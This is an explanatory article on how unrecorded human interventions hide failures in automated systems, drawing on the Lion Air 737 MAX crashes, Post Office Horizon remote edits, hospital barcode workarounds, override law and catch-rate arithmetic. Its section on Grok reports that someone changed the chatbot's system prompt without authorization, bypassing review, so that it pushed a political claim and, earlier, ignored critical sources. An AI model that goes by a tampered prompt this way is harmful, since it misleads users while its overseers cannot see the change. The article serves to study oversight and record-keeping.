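# Unmeasured human interventions and hidden risk in automated systems

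## What an unmeasured human intervention is

An unmeasured, or unrecorded, human intervention is an action by which a person changes an automated system's behaviour, data or outcome, but which can't be identified from the records used to monitor the system. Pilots take over from autopilots, clerks correct data before a program reads them, and workers finish jobs that software has left incomplete. Someone who sees only the results will credit them to the machine. The machine's own tendency to fail can then stay high, or grow, without anyone noticing. The subject has no founding paper or discipline of its own, and research on it is spread across safety science, control theory, causal inference (the study of how to distinguish causes from associations) and studies of people who work with algorithms.

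Two flights by the same airliner, nine hours apart, contain most of the elements.

### Lion Air flights 043 and 610

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8. The sensor measures the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety investigators, the replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it. Nobody caught the error before the aircraft left for Jakarta that evening as flight 043.

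The false reading set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals. MCAS pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acts when the angle of attack is high, the flaps are up and a pilot is flying by hand, and on this aircraft it relied on a single sensor. As flight 043 left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of an approaching stall, and it kept shaking for about 96 minutes until landing. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again each time the pilots tried to trim it back up. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned that the aircraft was diving. The first officer, who had taken the controls, found the column too heavy to hold. After 12 activations in about three minutes and 40 seconds, the captain threw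 the switches that stop all electric trim commands, and the nose-down movement stopped. When he turned the electric trim back on a few minutes later, the movement returned almost at once. He cut it out again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

In Jakarta the captain entered three items in the maintenance log: disagreements between the two pilots' airspeed readings and between their altitude readings, and a warning light for the system that gives the controls their feel. He left out the stall warning that shook the control column, the runaway stabiliser, the use of the cut-out switches and the manual trimming. KNKT attributed the omissions to an incomplete understanding of how the symptoms were related; he thought the airspeed fault had caused the stall warning. The switches were also back in their normal position after landing, which removed a clue that an engineer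 might have noticed.

The captain also filed an electronic safety report, which described a trim system "running to the wrong direction" but left out the stall warning and the switches. Lion Air's safety department acknowledged the report at about 8.30 the next morning, two hours after the crash. A duty manager who received the same text by messaging app took it for a routine technical problem. KNKT judged that the captain's flight met the legal definition of a serious incident and required an investigation.

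An engineer worked through the items in the log overnight. He flushed part of the air-pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector, ran tests that showed no faults, and released the aircraft at 2.30 a.m. It took off as flight 610 at about 6.20 with 189 people aboard. The control column shook, the readings disagreed and, once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain trimmed against it about twenty times in a little over five minutes and kept the aircraft under control. He then asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer's corrections were too short. About 11 minutes after take-off the aircraft dived into the sea, killing everyone aboard.

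KNKT found that the second crew, unaware of the earlier stall warning and uncommanded trim, could not predict what might happen or prepare for it. The investigators also called the incomplete report a hazard in itself, since it might leave engineers unable to keep the aircraft airworthy. These findings do not show that a full log entry would have saved flight 610, and the evidence is mixed. The captain of flight 043 had talked with the Denpasar engineer about the new sensor before departure, and the investigators thought this helped him identify the problem. But the cockpit recording from flight 610 contains no discussion even of the problems that were in the log, so the crew might not have discussed a longer entry either. The repair procedures for disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes also could not have uncovered a biased sensor. An alert that would have pointed to the sensor did not work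 on this aircraft, because the software tied it to an optional indicator that Lion Air had not chosen.

Using the cut-out switches on flight 043 ended that emergency but left the aircraft just as likely to have another. Fixing the underlying problem required a design change. In its statement on the final report, Boeing said MCAS would now turn on only if both sensors agreed, and would activate only once in response to a false reading.

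### Systems, interventions, records and monitoring

An *automated system* is a machine or program that carries out some part of a task without a person directing each step. MCAS and a household thermostat are both examples. An *intervention* is any human action that changes what the system does, the data it works on or the consequences of its work. A *record* is a stored trace of events that someone can consult later, such as a logbook, a database or a sensor file. *Monitoring* is regularly using records to judge how well a system is working and whether it needs attention.

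A record can exist without being part of monitoring. At Lion Air, the maintenance log was the only source for the daily watch on aircraft faults. KNKT found that an earlier fault on the same aircraft, the loss of the captain's speed and altitude displays, appeared twice in the log on 26 and 27 October but three times in the flight data recorder. The difference could matter because both companies had a rule for spotting faults repeated within 30 days, and each missing entry makes the threshold harder to reach. Lion Air's manual set that threshold at two occurrences, and its maintenance contractor's set it at three.

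Choosing which events to count matters as much as choosing where to monitor. A tally of accidents includes only the harm that remains after people intervene, so flight 043 looks the same as any other safe arrival.

### Four kinds of intervention

A *rescue* stops a failure of the automation from becoming harm. For example, a driver grabs the wheel when the lane-keeping system steers the car towards a roadside barrier. The captain's use of the cut-out switches was also a rescue. Boeing had relied on pilots to perform such rescues in its safety assessment, where it classed an unintended MCAS activation as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed crews would respond correctly and in time. KNKT observed that such analyses leave human error out of the probabilities, even though they often rely on the crew to contain a failure.

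An *override* replaces the system's recommendation or output with a human decision. For example, ordering software recommends that a baker prepare 40 loaves for Monday, but she makes 25 because she knows the school next door is closed. An override doesn't necessarily mean that the system failed. The software may lack information that the baker has, or the baker may be wrong.

A *silent change* is a person's edit to a system's data, settings or instructions whose effect later looks like the system's own behaviour. For example, someone at home moves the heating schedule forward by an hour. The boiler's history then shows it starting at six, and a reader could easily suppose that the controller had learned when the family gets up.

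*Hidden labour* is work that people do inside a service that its provider presents or measures as automatic. For example, a company might advertise an expenses app that reads receipts automatically. When a photograph is too blurred for the software, a clerk types in the total, and the customer sees it displayed just as if the software had read it.

An intervention can be of more than one kind. A nurse who rejects a dose that a program recommended is overriding the program, and if the dose would have hurt the patient, her override is also a rescue. Her action looks the same either way, so identifying it as a rescue requires knowing what the dose would have done.

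An intervention of any of these kinds may reduce risk, add to it or do neither, so counting interventions does not measure how many disasters were averted. The Lion Air case has examples of all three effects. Cutting out the electric trim reduced the risk, and turning it back on a few minutes later briefly restored the risk. The new sensor that the engineer fitted in Denpasar fixed the existing fault but introduced the one that led to the crash. The flushing and cleaning in Jakarta left the real fault untouched.

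### Three ways to be missing from the record

Some interventions leave no trace, so they cannot be reconstructed once the people involved have forgotten them. The sensor test in Denpasar is nearly such a case. The engineer moved the new sensor's vane to three positions and read the values, but he did not record them, although his company's procedures required it. Later trials showed that the method could detect a bias as large as the sensor's. The photographs he supplied as proof were not valid evidence, and KNKT could not establish whether the test had succeeded.

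In other cases, the action is recorded but the reason for it is not. A little over four minutes after flight 610 took off, the flight data recorder registered the flaps beginning to retract, but the cockpit voice recorder captured no discussion of it. MCAS works only with the flaps up, so the retraction restarted the automatic nose-down commands, as the recorded times confirm. The data do not show whether the crew retracted the flaps out of routine or to try to solve the problem. An analyst who wants to count rescues has the same difficulty with any record that lists people's actions without their reasons.

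The remaining possibility is that an intervention is recorded in data that monitoring does not use. The flight data recorder on flight 043 recorded the second at which the intervention stopped the automatic trimming, but daily monitoring of the aircraft relied only on the log. KNKT noted that the maintenance contractor did not use the fault history in the aircraft's maintenance computer for this either.

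These cases need different remedies. If nobody consults a record, someone needs to start reading it. If a record shows an action but no reason, someone needs to ask the person who took it while they still remember why. If the intervention left no trace, the only option is to estimate.

### What would have happened otherwise

Calling an action a rescue means claiming that there would have been harm without it. Researchers call what would have happened under the alternative action the *counterfactual outcome*, and nobody can observe it directly. Flight 043, for example, cannot be flown again to compare what happens with and without its trim cut out.

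Flight 610 is the closest comparison to flight 043 without the cut-out switches, since it involved the same aircraft and the same faulty sensor, and its crew did not use them. However, it doesn't establish how flight 043 would have ended without the switches, because the flights differed in other ways. The first crew had an extra pilot in the cockpit and a captain who knew about the sensor, and they declared an urgent condition to air traffic control. None of this was true of the second crew, who also had to deal with eight heading changes from controllers while struggling to control the aircraft. Their first officer had a training record of trouble with manual handling. Any of these differences may have affected both whether the crew found the switches and how the flight ended.

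A factor that affects both a decision and its outcome is a *confounder*, and the distortion it causes is *confounding*. Suppose, for example, that drivers of cars with lane-keeping systems make 10,000 trips, 1,000 of them on ice, and that taking the wheel from the system halves the chance of an accident whatever the road conditions. Drivers mostly take over on ice.

| Road | Driver takes over | Driver leaves it to the system |
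|---|---|---|
| Ice | 40 accidents in 800 trips (5%) | 20 accidents in 200 trips (10%) |
| Dry | 1 accident in 200 trips (0.5%) | 88 accidents in 8,800 trips (1%) |
| All trips | 41 accidents in 1,000 trips (4.1%) | 108 accidents in 9,000 trips (1.2%) |

Someone who has only the bottom row will conclude that taking over more than triples the risk, when in fact it halves it. Ice made drivers more likely to take over and also caused accidents. If the data include road conditions, the analyst can compare icy trips with other icy trips, and the error disappears. If they don't, the ice is an *unmeasured confounder*, and collecting more of the same data will not reveal the mistake. If the takeovers are also unrecorded, the analyst cannot even divide the trips into the table's columns.

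### Three meanings of "control variable"

The phrase "control variable" means different things in several of the fields relevant to this subject.

To a statistician, a control variable is a measured quantity included in an analysis to avoid mistaking its influence for that of something else. The full name, *statistical control variable*, avoids confusion. Such a variable helps only if someone has recorded it. In the example above, the state of the road is the control variable.

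Engineers and some psychologists use the term *controlled variable* for a quantity that a person or device holds near a target by counteracting disturbances through feedback. A thermostat does this with room temperature. The captain of flight 610 did it with altitude, using nose-up trim to counteract MCAS. As long as he succeeded, the altitude showed little sign of his effort, which was visible in the stream of trim inputs. The first officer was busy with a checklist and was not following the flight path. When he took over, the aircraft's steadiness depended on work that he had not seen and that the captain had not described to him.

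In the study of large systems such as power grids and ecosystems, a *slow variable* is a condition that changes gradually and determines how large a failure can become. A typical example is a grid's spare capacity. Customers don't notice whether the grid has plenty of spare capacity or almost none, because the lights are on either way. But when a line fails, the amount of spare capacity determines whether a few streets lose power or a whole region does.

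## How interventions escape the record, and what a usable record contains

The captain of flight 043 had a log to fill in but left things out of it. Other interventions are lost because the software lets people make changes without creating an entry, or because the entry is the same whatever they did.

### Remote edits to Post Office accounts

Around 2000 the British Post Office introduced Horizon, a computer system run by Fujitsu for sales and accounts, in all its branches. Subpostmasters, who run branches under contract to the Post Office, counted their cash and stock at the end of each trading period, and Horizon compared the count with its running total. If the count fell short, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. Payne (2025) reported in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* that faulty Fujitsu software led to the wrongful prosecution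 and conviction of about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015.

When a group of subpostmasters led by Alan Bates sued, one question for the High Court was whether Fujitsu's staff could remotely insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. In *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, the judge, Fraser (2019), found that they could. The two sides had disputed this before the trial, but Fujitsu's employees had accepted the account of Richard Roll, a former colleague, by the time they testified. One of them confirmed that an inserted transaction would look as though the subpostmaster had made it.

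Fujitsu kept no logs of its privileged users, the employees with the most powerful access, before 2009. From then until July 2015, the logs showed when these users logged on and off, but not what they did in between. The experts on both sides thought even the later logs held too little to be useful as evidence about remote access. They also agreed that anyone with a privileged role called APPSUP could do more or less anything to the data. Everyone in Fujitsu's software support centre had this role for many years, although internal documents recorded that they should not. Ernst & Young identified weaknesses in the controls on privileged access in a 2011 audit, but the weaknesses persisted.

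The subpostmasters' expert counted 2,175 uses of the APPSUP role between 2009 and 2019 in the available logs. The Post Office's expert put that at about one each working day. Neither could tell the court what people had used the role to do. Fujitsu's witnesses described the work as support, but they had not examined the logs in any detail. Staff wrote change records for some alterations. Fraser called that process piecemeal because staff had written a fair number of the records after the event, and in many cases the person who raised a change was also supposed to monitor it.

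Subpostmasters also intervened in the accounts, using their own money. A branch could not open for the next trading period until its books balanced. If the shortfall was under £150, the subpostmaster had to put cash in the till; if it was larger, she could instead ask the Post Office for time to pay. Once she added the cash, the till matched Horizon's figure. Horizon gave her no way to record a dispute, and a Fujitsu witness agreed that the designers had left this out on purpose. A payment that covered a miscount therefore looked the same in the accounts as one that covered a software error.

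The Post Office's own accounting staff did a much larger share of the correcting. When a branch's figures disagreed with those of a bank or another client, they issued a "transaction correction" to the branch. They have issued more than 100,000 of these every year since 2006. The Post Office's expert relied on the corrections when he called Horizon robust. Fraser rejected the argument because people decided on the corrections outside the system. For most of Horizon's life, nobody kept figures on how many corrections repaired its own errors. The corrections could also be wrong. Subpostmasters disputed some that involved the bank Santander, and about one in four of those disputed turned out to be mistaken.

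Lottery sales show roughly how much of this work a missing piece of software could create. Lottery terminals ran on a separate computer system with no electronic feed into Horizon, and in 2007 the Post Office issued lottery corrections worth about £22.8 million. In 2012 it introduced an automatic feed, and corrections that year totalled less than £1 million. Fraser took this as evidence that the feed had fixed a deficiency in Horizon, not carelessness by subpostmasters. The feed can't explain the whole decline, though, because the total had already fallen to £4.5 million in 2011.

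To close the gap, Horizon needed a log of each privileged command, recording who ran it, the values before and after, and the fault report that prompted the change. Fujitsu's support staff should not have been able to alter this log, and the branch's own accounts should have marked the transaction as Fujitsu's. A subpostmaster or a court could then have checked whether a remote edit was involved in a loss. The log would not have exposed Horizon's many bugs, and Fraser made no finding about what caused the losses at any particular branch.

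The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has so far published one volume that bears on what the Post Office knew. The volume mainly covers the human impact and redress, but the inquiry's chairman, Wyn Williams, also concluded that a number of employees knew, or should have known, that the older version of Horizon could make errors. Meanwhile, he wrote, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". According to a journalist's account, Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026), participants heard in mid-2026 that the rest of the report was very unlikely to appear before September.

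### Workarounds in hospitals

Nurses change the results of hospital systems all day by working around whatever is missing or broken, without the special access that Fujitsu's staff had.

For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003), Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson followed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and noted 194 failures. About 86% were what they called problems, such as missing supplies or information, and the rest were errors in carrying out a task. A nurse who found no clean linen would typically fetch some from another ward and carry on. They called this first-order problem solving. The nurses seldom did second-order problem solving, which also involves dealing with the cause or telling someone who can. Because the patient got clean sheets, the people responsible for the linen supply had no reason to think it was failing.

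Tucker and Edmondson traced the nurses' behavior partly to qualities that hospitals prize, including personal vigilance and the ability to solve a problem without bothering anyone. The study is small, and nurses may behave differently with a researcher beside them. It also covers hospital work in general, and most of the failures the nurses compensated for were not in automated systems.

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Ross Koppel and colleagues studied systems in which a nurse scans a code on the patient's wristband and another on the drug, and the computer checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time match the order. They shadowed nurses at two hospitals, interviewed staff and managers at five, sat in on meetings and analysed a log of overrides. They found 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes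 on carts, doorjambs or scanners, and others carried several patients' drugs on one cart, already scanned. The causes were mostly mundane, such as wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, smudged labels, dying batteries and patchy wireless coverage.

The log shows that nurses overrode the system's alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medications, but it counts only overrides made through the software's own override function. When a nurse scans a copy of a patient's bar code on a doorjamb, the computer records a successful identity check, even though the patient may be in another room. If a hospital's override rate falls, it cannot tell from the log whether the wristbands have improved or nurses are scanning more copies. Koppel and colleagues listed possible consequences, such as a wrong drug or a wrong dose, but did not measure how often patients were harmed.

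More detailed override logging would not reveal the use of the copied codes. A hospital could give every printed bar code its own serial number, so that the computer can tell the wristband from the sticker on the cart. It could also let nurses report the cause in a tap or two ("wristband unreadable", "no signal") and send each report to whoever replaces wristbands or repairs the network. No computer logs missing linen, so a hospital would have to learn of the shortage from the nurses or by sending someone to watch.

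### Changes to a chatbot's instructions

Some automated systems now partly follow instructions written in ordinary prose. A *system prompt* is text that a developer places before every conversation to instruct a language model. Anyone who can edit that text can change what the model tells millions of people, without any programming or retraining.

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated posts on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a public statement that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorization at about 3.15 that morning, Pacific time, bypassing its review process for prompts. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In the statement, xAI did not name the person or quote the instruction. In February an xAI executive had blamed an employee for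 another prompt change, which told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

To users, the May replies looked like Grok's own opinions. Testing the underlying model would have found nothing, because nobody had altered it. People noticed within hours because the remarks were out of place, but an instruction to be slightly kinder to one politician could have stayed in place for months.

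xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to staff a monitoring team around the clock. A public copy helps outsiders only as long as it matches the text in use. A tighter record would pair each version of the prompt with its author, its approver and the exact words that changed, and would stamp every reply with the version that produced it. An investigator could then sort the replies by version and see when the behaviour began. What happened inside xAI that night is known only from the company's own account.

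### The fields of a usable record

A record of an intervention needs to include when it happened, who acted, what state the system was in, what the system would have done, what the person did instead, why, and how it turned out. The table gives these details for the rescue on flight 043, based on what the Indonesian investigators later established.

| Field | What belongs in it | Flight 043 |
|---|---|---|
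| Time | When the person acted, and separately when someone made the entry | The second at which automatic trimming stopped |
| Actor | An identifiable person or post, never a shared account | The captain |
| System state | Inputs, settings and software version | Flaps up; left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 21 degrees too high |
| Output without the intervention | What the system was about to do or recommend | More nose-down trim |
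| Action | What the person changed | Cut out the electric trim, restored it, cut it out again, then had the crew trim by hand |
| Reason | What the person believed at the time | Trim "running to the wrong direction" |
| Outcome | What followed, including later effects | Nose-down movement stopped, returned with the electric trim, and stopped again; safe landing |

The captain could not have written this entry because he didn't know how far the sensor was off, and MCAS was not in his manual. A machine should generally fill in the first five fields, since it can record them exactly without distracting someone in the middle of an emergency. Only the person who intervened can supply the reason. The outcome is often recorded later in a different database, as when a patient returns to hospital a week after a nurse rejected a dose, so each entry needs an identifier that links it to the outcome.

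Of the seven fields, records most often lack the output the system would have produced without the intervention, which an analyst needs to compare the person's decision with the machine's. How hard it is to capture depends on the system. A program that recommends a dose can store the recommendation before anyone sees it. For a database edit, the old value is enough. If someone changed a chatbot's prompt, engineers can run the earlier prompt on the same questions, several times if the model's answers vary randomly. A system that steers continuously is harder, because after the person takes over, the machine is responding to a situation the person has changed. Engineers can let the software go on computing commands without carrying them out, but those commands increasingly differ from the ones it would have given had it stayed in control. Even a perfect entry in this field leaves out the consequences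 the machine's choice would have had.

The recorded system state should include the original inputs, before anyone changed them. An official who wants a particular answer can alter the inputs until the program gives it, and a record of only the final inputs will look like a normal case.

Readers should be more sceptical of the reason field than of the others. The captain's entry would have been sincere but only partly right, since he blamed the airspeed fault for the stall warning. Such an entry is evidence of what the person believed. A short list of options makes reasons easy to count, but it should include "not sure", or people who aren't sure will pick something else.

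*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework by Gaube, Langer and colleagues, widens what has to count as an action by defining intervention to include correcting an output, halting a process, flagging or escalating a case, and retraining or redesigning the system. They point out that several people often share oversight. For example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, while a developer watches for a gradual decline across thousands. If the radiologist's corrections and the developer's retraining are in separate records, it is unclear which led to a later improvement. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which nobody can assess from a record that lists actions but not outcomes.

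The record must also include the cases in which nobody intervened, because twelve overrides in a month are 24% of 50 recommendations but only 0.24% of 5,000. The people whose actions it covers must not be able to edit it. Recording the time of the action separately from the time of the entry, as in the first row of the table, partly guards against after-the-fact paperwork like that found at Fujitsu.

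### What the law requires

The record-keeping duties in the European Union's AI Act cover "high-risk" systems, but none of them applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including much medical equipment.

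Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and to stop it. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the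 system, and requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

So the Act requires that people be able to override the system and that the system log events, but it does not generally require the log to include overrides. A careful provider will log them anyway. If a loan officer clicks "reject recommendation", the software can easily store the click along with the recommendation. But if she instead asks a colleague to retype the applicant's income, the log will show an ordinary application and result. The four articles do not oblige anyone to record such informal interventions, although a deployer's duty to monitor the system might lead a diligent one to look for them.

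The Act would probably have missed all three cases above. Horizon and the bar-code scanners ran on conventional software, which falls outside the Act's definition of AI, and a chatbot on a social network is not in itself a high-risk use. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, given that the High Court in 2019 was asking about Horizon edits from as far back as 2000. Subpostmasters could see their own transaction logs for even less time, 42 days and later 60.

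American bank regulators had the clearest rule on overrides until they withdrew it in April 2026. In their 2011 guidance on models, known as SR 11-7, they treated overrides as a sign that a model had limitations or was not working as intended. They told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides, track how the overridden cases turned out, and consider rebuilding the model if overrides were frequent or consistently improved on it. This is close to the full record described above because it covers both reasons and outcomes.

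The replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other agencies, does not mention overrides. It refers only to overlays and adjustments, which usually means changes to a model's output across the board, such as adding a tenth to every estimate of losses. An override concerns a single case, as when a loan officer approves someone the model would have refused. The older guidance covered a model user who "altered" an output, even if the bank's software had no override button, but the replacement has no equivalent sentence. A bank could still read a duty to record overrides into the new text, since the documentation section refers to tracking "exceptions" and the monitoring section to comparing outputs with real outcomes. But the Federal Reserve attached no penalty to ignoring the guidance, aimed it mainly at banks with more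 than $30 billion in assets, and left out generative and agentic AI as too new.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also used *Model Risk Management* (2026) to withdraw its examiners' booklet on models and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. Banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the earlier framework, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick. Many will presumably keep tracking overrides out of habit or self-interest. A bank that stops will not face criticism for that alone, unless poor management of its models amounts to an unsafe practice or breaks some other law.

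### Surveillance, blame and false entries

A complete log of interventions also records how the people who make them work. A manager could use a nurse's overrides to work out how fast she gives out drugs and how often she departs from procedure. Nurses and their unions have good reason to ask who will read the log.

Worse, the log could discourage the actions it is meant to count. Operators sometimes don't override an output because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the EDPS, the data protection supervisor for the EU's institutions. If each override creates a permanent entry under the operator's name and acceptances create none, accepting is the safest course for her career. Pilots who hesitate to report routine rescues are making a similar calculation, as are the vehicle firms that won't publish how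 often their staff step in.

People who have to make an entry may make a false one. Fujitsu's Horizon technicians closed each fault report with a code for its cause. A Fujitsu manager summarised those codes for the court, and Fraser dismissed the summary as wholly unreliable. In some of the reports, visiting engineers or the Post Office's own auditors had watched the fault happen and ruled out user error, but Fujitsu still coded it as user error. A compulsory reason field would have collected more false entries like these.

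A complete record can also be unavailable to the people who need it. Horizon's audit store was the only source that held every keystroke from the branches. But the Post Office had to request the data from Fujitsu, which charged for it, and subpostmasters had no direct access, so those facing an unexplained shortfall could not check the record themselves.

The usual answer is to protect people who report, and aviation has done this the longest. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in accounts of what went wrong, and NASA removes their names before analysts use the reports. The FAA generally waives fines and suspensions for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. NASA was put in charge largely because it has no power to punish anyone.

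In 2001 Denmark's parliament changed the law so that aviation staff could report in confidence without fear of punishment. The Danish air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year of the new scheme, up from 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) by the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry group. Nearly all the increase must have come from events that controllers had previously kept to themselves, because the number of events is very unlikely to have risen 65-fold in a year. Some of the new reports were no doubt trivial, and the count does not show whether flying became safer.

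These schemes answer the objection about blame better than the others, but they offer limited protection for workarounds. The American waiver covers inadvertent violations, and a nurse who tapes a bar code to a doorjamb does so deliberately. Voluntary reports also can't provide a rate, because nobody knows how many people didn't report. Removing names makes people willing to report, but it also makes their reports harder to match to the machine's log. A neutral body could match them first and then remove the names, so that the record includes both the logged action and the person's reason for it, given in confidence.

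How much to log should depend on who is acting and how often. Privileged edits like Fujitsu's are rare enough to record in full, at about one a day by the experts' estimate, and the few people who make them have power over others' accounts. A full log protects the account holders. Fujitsu had no such log, so subpostmasters could not show that someone else had made an entry under their name. Nurses' workarounds are far more common, and the nurses who use them have little power and much to lose. A hospital will probably learn more by recording causes anonymously and watching a sample of shifts than by logging every departure from procedure.

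## How unseen rescues lower the measured failure rate

An organisation with no usable record of rescues can still count accidents, complaints and losses, and most monitoring relies on such counts. But these counts depend on both how often the automation fails and how often people catch the failures, so a machine that fails often but is usually caught in time can have the same count as one that rarely fails.

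### Two pharmacies with the same record

The *underlying failure rate* is how often the automation would cause harm if nobody intervened. The *catch rate* is the share of those failures that people stop in time. The harm that gets past them is the *observed harm rate*:

observed harm rate = underlying failure rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose two pharmacies use robots to pick drugs from the shelves, and a pharmacist checks each bag before handing it over. The robot at Mill Street makes 10 harmful mistakes per 1,000 prescriptions, and the pharmacist there catches 99% of them. The robot at Station Road makes 0.2 per 1,000, and its pharmacist catches half of them.

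| | Mill Street | Station Road |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's harmful mistakes per 1,000 prescriptions | 10 | 0.2 |
| Share the pharmacist catches | 99% | 50% |
| Patients harmed per 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Patients harmed per 1,000 with no pharmacist | 10 | 0.2 |
| Harm multiplied by | 100 | 2 |

If the owner replaced both pharmacists with collection lockers, harm would double at Station Road and rise a hundredfold at Mill Street. Removing people who catch failures multiplies harm by 1 ÷ (1 − catch rate), so harm grows by the largest factor where they caught the largest share of failures.

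No amount of data on patient harm alone can determine the robot's own failure rate. Statisticians call such a quantity *non-identifiable*. After a million prescriptions, each pharmacy would have harmed about 100 patients, enough to place the harm rate between roughly 0.08 and 0.12 per 1,000. But the robot's failure rate could still be anything from 0.1 per 1,000, if the pharmacist catches nothing, to 1,000 per 1,000, if the robot gets every prescription wrong and she catches 99.99%.

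If the pharmacists logged the errors they caught, the owner would see 9.9 per 1,000 at Mill Street and 0.1 at Station Road. Adding the harms to these figures would give each robot's failure rate. Attempts to estimate how often airline pilots step in for every accident use the same reasoning.

Harm counts can hide improvement as well as danger. Suppose Mill Street buys a better robot, which makes one harmful mistake per 1,000, and the pharmacist, who now rarely finds anything, starts to catch only 90%. The pharmacy still harms 0.1 patients per 1,000, although the new robot makes a tenth as many harmful mistakes. A small lapse in checking also matters more at Mill Street with its original robot than at Station Road. If the catch rate falls by one percentage point, harm doubles at Mill Street but rises by only 2% at Station Road.

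The formula assumes that interventions are harmless, but a pharmacist who "corrects" a correct prescription adds a harm that would disappear if she were removed. It also uses an average catch rate. A pharmacist might catch every wrong drug and miss every wrong strength, so her 99% would not apply to a robot that mostly gets strengths wrong.

A log of catches also leaves out failures that people prevent earlier. In *Measurement-Access Risk Frontiers for Autonomous Scientific Control*, Peng (2026) points out that people doing laboratory work by hand use observations that nobody has turned into data, such as the texture of a precipitate or the age of a reagent. Some of those observations may be lost when robots take over. Peng proves that a controller's expected squared error cannot fall below the uncertainty that remains after the best use of its record. For example, suppose a reaction yields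 80% with dry reagent and 40% with damp, and half the batches are damp. Without a measure of dampness, the controller's best prediction is 60%, which is wrong by 20 points every time. A technician who throws away damp reagent removes that problem before the robot starts, so it never appears in a list of the robot's near misses. Peng's result rests on mathematics and simulations, not on a comparison of real laboratories with and without technicians.

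### A formula for expected loss

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) adds cost to the multiplication. It models the expected loss per decision as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure turns into harm at a given level of automation (one minus the catch rate), times the average cost of the harm.

Srivastava and Sah illustrate the method with invented figures for a lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month. Some failure occurs in 3% of applications, and each failure that does harm costs $50,000. If the lender automates almost everything, 85% of failures get through, causing 25.5 harmful decisions and $1.275 million in expected losses a month. If people review most approvals, 15% get through, causing 4.5 harmful decisions and $225,000 in expected losses. Because the inputs are invented, the saving of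 about 82% is not evidence about any real lender.

Srivastava and Sah's analysis of a real case has the same problem as the pharmacy example. In August 2012, faulty new software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah put the firm's maximum exposure at $500 million, assume a 90% chance that a failure would get through, and calculate a failure probability of about 98%. If they had assumed that every failure gets through, they would have got 88%. They also mistakenly put one day's loss into a formula for average losses. A firm whose software updates failed once in fifty times could have lost the same $440 million on the day one failed.

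Elsewhere they recognise that the calculation lacks the data to measure the failure probability separately. For that, they write, an organisation needs tests with known error rates or a log of failures that people caught before they took effect. They leave all empirical testing to later work.

### When every operator is busy

The catch rate also depends on whether anyone is free to catch a failure. Suppose a company runs driverless delivery vans and has ten operators in a control room. When a van's software can't handle a situation, the van calls an operator, and each call takes five minutes on average. The van can't wait, so if all ten operators are busy, nobody catches the failure.

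The *Erlang loss formula*, which the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges, gives the share of calls that find everyone busy. For *N* operators it is

share missed = (*a*^*N* / *N*!) ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^*N* / *N*!)

where *a* is the work arriving each hour, measured in operator-hours. Sixty five-minute calls make five operator-hours of work, so *a* is 5, and at 120 calls it is 10.

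| Calls an hour | Average share of operators busy | Calls missed | Missed calls an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | 0.02% | 0.006, or about one in six days |
| 60 | 49% | 1.8% | 1.1 |
| 90 | 68% | 10.0% | 9.0 |
| 120 | 79% | 21.5% | 25.8 |

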